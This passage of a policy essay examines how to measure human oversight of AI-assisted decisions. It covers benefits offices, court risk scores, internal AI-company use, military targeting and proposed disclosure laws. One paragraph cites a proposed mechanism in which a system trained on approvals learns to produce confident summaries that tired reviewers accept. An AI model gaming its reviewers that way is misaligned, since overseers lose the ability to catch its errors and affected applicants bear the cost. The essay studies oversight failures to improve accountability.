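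The design of the task also affects how often people override AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. An office where accepting a recommendation takes one click and changing it takes a written justification would probably see few overrides, even when the advice is poor. Checking is also harder in some fields, and the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to AI as its output becomes harder to verify, and that adding explanations doesn't reliably help.

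#### Reviewers who do not defer

The evidence that human review fails is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online participants who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it, such as guessing whether someone would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic work found a much weaker effect or none. A benefits officer is closer to the experts, but one with a heavy quota has a reason to hurry.

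Courts provide evidence from real decisions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, concludes that algorithmic risk scores have had at most a very modest effect. The first randomised trial in the field, with 1,891 cases, found no effect on its main outcomes, and another study found that the influence of automated recommendations fell over time. But a risk score is only a number or category, and an agent that argues for its recommendation may be more persuasive, as one was for the analysts Herdagdelen and colleagues studied.

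Review can also improve on what the AI does alone. In a randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists judged that 6.5% of a medical model's responses contained clinically significant invented content. Doctors who worked with the model usually noticed this content, and the combination produced fewer errors overall.

These results differ too widely for anyone to infer the quality of review in the two offices from research done elsewhere, so each office would have to test its own officers. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised trial of how hundreds of child-protection professionals used an algorithm's information in real cases, which shows that a public agency can take part in such research.

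### Five gaps and what would fill them

| Gap | Measurement that would fill it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| How many decisions there are | A register of decisions, with AI's part in each | Agreeing on what counts as one decision |
| What is at stake | Size, duration and reversibility of the effects, and who pays for mistakes | More data about the people affected |
| Quality of human review | Planted errors, and a sample of cases that officers decide before seeing the advice | Staff time and monitoring of employees |
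| Ability to reverse or withdraw | Trials without the system, and the time it takes to change a criterion | Slower decisions and more trained staff |
| Whether institutions respond to people | Appeals, the changes that follow them, and interviews with people who did not appeal | Years of follow-up |

#### Counting decisions

Usage logs don't record the decisions people make without AI, so they can't be used to calculate the share of all decisions that AI influences. Suppose a state has 20 benefits offices with 1,000 cases each. If two offices use AI for all their cases, it influences 10% of the state's decisions, and if ten offices do, it influences 50%. The developer would see five times as many requests in the second case, but a much larger state that used AI for only a small share of its decisions could produce the same number.

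Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, note that comparable company-level data on delegated tasks, human overrides and the completeness of audit logs are not yet available globally. Collecting them would require a common unit for counting decisions. A single benefits case can involve separate judgements about income, household, residence and amount, so one office could report 1,000 decisions and another 4,000 for the same work. Governments could avoid most of this problem by counting only outcomes that take legal effect, such as a grant or a refusal, but companies have no equally clear unit.

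#### Recording the stakes

An average over all decisions can hide how much time an office spends on the serious ones. Suppose 950 of the quick office's cases are routine renewals that take ten seconds each, and the other 50 would end somebody's benefits. The monthly total of 20,000 seconds leaves three and a half minutes for each of those 50. The average is still twenty seconds per case, the same as in an office that spends twenty seconds on every case.

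It also matters whom a mistake harms, and the study of six welfare systems records whether it is the state or the recipient. Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) describes MiDAS, an earlier automated system in Michigan. MiDAS flagged any discrepancy in the data as fraud, however minor, and required the applicant to respond within ten days, so a small database error became a serious problem for the applicant.

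Researchers could combine the stakes into a single weighted score, but people disagree about how many delayed payments equal one wrongful accusation of fraud. If researchers instead published the override and catch rates separately for each level of stakes, readers could make that judgement themselves.

#### Testing review

Besides planting errors, an office could have officers record their own decision on some cases before they see the AI's advice. Comparing their decisions before and after seeing the advice would show how much it changes them. In the two offices, 100 such cases a month would take about 75 hours. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this practice as a safeguard too, because it stops the advice from anchoring the officer's judgement. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, the practice reduces overreliance, but people prefer and trust designs that don't make them decide first.

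The record should also include the conditions under which overseers work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overseers need to know they may override the system, to have trained on cases where it was wrong, and to have information about its confidence and limits when they decide. They must also be able to override it without hurting their careers when they have output targets. Officers in the quick office might recognise every error and still sign, because their manager ranks them by cases closed. If planted errors were the only test, this would look like inattention. *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), from the Center for Democracy and Technology and Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, covers oversight of AI in public benefits and drew on a workshop that included recipients. Digital Government Hub's summary of the report lists adequate resources, transparent interfaces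 and structured feedback among the practices that make intervention possible.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers in this way is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. If managers rewarded ten-minute reviews, for example, officers could leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it.

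Another risk is that the vendor treats approvals as evidence that its system is right. The quick office approves 99.7% of recommendations, which would look like near-perfect accuracy. Mitchell and colleagues argue that training on such approvals could teach a system to produce confident summaries that tired reviewers accept. This mechanism is only proposed, and no one has yet measured how often it occurs.

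#### Reversing and withdrawing

A trial without the system would test whether an office still has the skill and staff to work without it. It would be wrong to stop payments for a test, so the office could keep the system running in the background and switch back if a backlog grew. A trial on 100 cases would be easier to run and would test the officers' skill, but not whether there are enough of them to handle 1,000.

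Officers may lose skill even in the slow office. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people with less practice at the work they must take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task unaided. Theirs is a position paper that relies heavily on evidence from older automation and early self-reports, so we don't know how quickly benefits officers would lose their skill. Repeating the same trial every year would measure this.

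Contracts can also make withdrawal hard. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how societies can correct their use of AI, proposes that before buying a high-impact system, public bodies settle how people can appeal and on what terms the body can leave the contract. Data on this would cover the notice period, the cost of moving the records elsewhere, and how long the last change to the system's criteria took.

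#### Responding to people

Appeals are the most direct evidence of whether applicants can challenge a decision, but the success rate can be misleading because it covers only people who appeal. According to Route Fifty, MiDAS averaged an applicant's income over the whole period instead of using individual pay cheques. Suppose a similar rule wrongly refuses 200 seasonal workers, of whom 40 appeal and 30 win. The office can report that 75% of appeals succeed, even though 170 people still don't have the money they were owed.

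A better measure would track whether the office then changed the rule, how long that took, and whether it reopened the other 170 cases. *Who Can Change Course?* similarly recommends testing shared data projects by whether new evidence led to corrections in policy and practice. Few appeals can mean that applicants are satisfied or that they have given up, so researchers would also need to interview a random sample of people who were refused and did not appeal.

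Researchers could extend the same approach to voters. If a newly elected government changes who qualifies for a benefit, they could measure how long each office takes to apply the change. They would need the same measurement from before the office adopted AI. Many public bodies were slow to respond to people long before they used AI, so a long delay alone can't show that voters' influence has fallen. These earlier measurements become harder to collect as more offices adopt AI.

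### Uses that the records miss

#### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model itself, so anyone can run it on their own machines. The developer receives no requests from those who run it this way and has no logs of their use. This gap in the data is probably largest for sensitive work. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, recommends considering locally run open models or an institution's own AI infrastructure for sensitive biomedical data. A benefits office with medical files might do the same, and its decisions would then be missing from every developer's statistics.

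Researchers could examine the software instead. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs an agent for its potential impact and the oversight it provides, without running the agent or using logs. This would show whether an officer has to sign before a decision takes effect. But the slow and quick offices would get the same score if they used the same software, because the code doesn't show what officers do during those ten minutes or twenty seconds.

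#### Internal use at AI companies

Developers also use their own models to build new ones, sometimes before anyone outside has access to them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) observes that outsiders have little oversight of this use and proposes that companies disclose information about the models' capabilities, how staff use them, the safeguards, and who governs their use. Wilmers and colleagues' study of Anthropic's workforce covers some of the same ground, but Anthropic could have chosen not to publish it.

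If agents at these companies choose which experiments to run and people approve the results at a glance, this affects everyone who later uses the model. Here too, the missing measurement is a record of consequential decisions and how they were reviewed, such as who approved a change to a model's training.

#### Governments and armed forces

Secrecy adds to the gap in government, most of all in military use. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports on a missile strike on 28 February 2026 that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The Pentagon's targeting platform runs Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an interview published in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. He also said the use did not violate the company's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

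His answer shows that a provider may be unable to establish what its model did, even after a disaster. Improving Anthropic's classifiers would not solve this problem if the company doesn't have the records. His answer is not evidence that Claude selected the school or that nobody checked the target.

Both benefits offices could also truthfully say that a human makes the final decision. Stan reports that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Even from this rate we can infer little about review, because many people may have worked in parallel and some may have examined targets days earlier. Only the armed forces could record how long reviewers spent, what they saw and how often they rejected a target. An inspector or legislative committee with security clearance could check those records without making them public.

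#### Agents dealing with agents

Suppose an applicant's agent files a claim, and the office's agent asks it for a missing payslip. The agents exchange 12 messages before a person sees anything. If they run on different companies' models, each company has access to only its own agent's side of the exchange. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) notes that frameworks for building agents differ in whether and how they log messages between agents, so both sides' records may be incomplete.

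A shared case number would let an auditor match the two sides' records and count how many steps no person was involved in. But anyone who held the number could also follow an applicant's dealings across several organisations, which is a considerable loss of privacy for the sake of a statistic.

### Who can check the figures

Where records exist, outsiders depend on what the holder releases. Anthropic says the data in its study of agents exist because it chose to build a way to collect them. Developers also choose when to replace a classifier or revise a published series, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done. Outsiders can't check the labels behind the published totals, and privacy rules prevent even Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand.

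Courts have sometimes forced AI developers to give access to their records. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes a copyright case in which a court ordered OpenAI to disclose logs of its models' output. Such an order applies to one lawsuit and doesn't create a regular source of data. The paper also covers a US proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, that would make developers publish monthly records of the data their models use when answering requests. Those records wouldn't cover the decisions in the models' output.

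#### Voluntary reports and surveys

The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), which senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced in April, is the closest proposal to a national system of usage data. AI providers and their business or government customers could send the Department of Labor totals for broad types of task, broken down by area, adult age range and period. The department would publish a database and report to Congress every year. Common categories would make it much easier to compare companies, which is nearly impossible with the labels they use now.

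Participation would be voluntary, and federal agencies could not hold a refusal against a company. The bill excludes AI systems a company designs mainly for its own internal use. It also bars data on a particular employer's performance and anything a contract makes confidential. If the slow and quick offices both took part, the database would show that they used AI for the same kind of task.

The published data also could not identify the company that supplied them. This protects participants, but outsiders would be unable to tell whether a jump in the figures came from a change in people's behaviour or from one provider's new classifier. Companies with unflattering numbers could decline to take part. Under the bill's main penalty, the department could take participating companies to court for knowingly misrepresenting their data.

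Two other proposals would strengthen official surveys. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *The Artificial Intelligence Data Authorization and Transparency (AI DATA) Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would include questions about AI adoption and its effects on workers in the Census Bureau's business survey every quarter for ten years. A guaranteed series would be valuable, especially if the bureau avoided another break like the one in 2025. The summary contains nothing about who makes or reviews decisions, and the survey would still exclude public offices unless its coverage changed. The Office of Representative Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft, has sections on AI questions in federal surveys and on voluntary reporting and data-sharing partnerships.

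#### Compulsory reports

Most proposals for compulsory reporting concern safety. PYMNTS (2026) reported in June on a House bill that would require developers of advanced AI to tell the federal government about serious safety failures, cybersecurity breaches and other high-risk incidents. The quick office would have nothing to report under such a rule, because an officer who signs without reading doesn't cause an incident that anybody notices.

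A broader duty to disclose would most likely cover AI companies' internal use of AI. Charnock and colleagues intend their list of disclosures partly for the periodic reports that developers must make under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). These reports could show how much of their own research AI companies delegate, but they would not cover the companies' customers.

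### Objections to measuring more

Privacy is a serious objection, because the records needed to study influence are more sensitive than a count of AI users. A benefits file may contain a person's illnesses, income and family disputes. Publishing only totals protects applicants but can remove the finding that matters. The quick office changes three decisions a month. A rule that suppresses groups smaller than 15, like the one Anthropic applies to tasks, would delete that figure. Pooling a year's data would give 36 changes, enough to publish, but the warning would come later.

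The work would also be a burden. Reviewing 50 planted cases and deciding another 100 unaided would take the slow office about 83 hours, half of what it spends on review in a month. The quick office would need more than 13 times its monthly review time. The offices that have saved the most labour therefore have the strongest reason to refuse. Testing once a quarter would reduce the burden, and a law could limit the duty to decisions with serious consequences, since it would make little sense to demand the same from a furniture retailer that uses AI to settle refunds.

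Vendors may object that catch rates and error counts reveal weaknesses in their products to competitors. Charnock and colleagues weigh similar risks and distinguish public documents from private reports to a regulator. A private report protects secrets, but the public has to trust the regulator's reading of it. Public offices can make publication a condition of the purchase. But under the Workforce Transparency Act as introduced, a confidentiality clause in the same contract would keep the data out of the national database.

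In its study of agents, Anthropic argues that it is too early to mandate specific patterns of interaction, such as human approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anything safer. It would prefer rules that focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from lighter rules, but its point is supported by the example of the quick office, where an officer approves every decision but may control almost none of them.

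The argument is much weaker against a duty to measure. An office that had to report its catch rate could still choose whether to approve each case, check a sample or watch the system as it runs. But the choice of test would favour some of these arrangements over others, because it is easier to slip a false case into a queue of applications than to plant a realistic error in the work of an agent that a person is watching live. A few agencies could try several tests side by side before any law required one of them.
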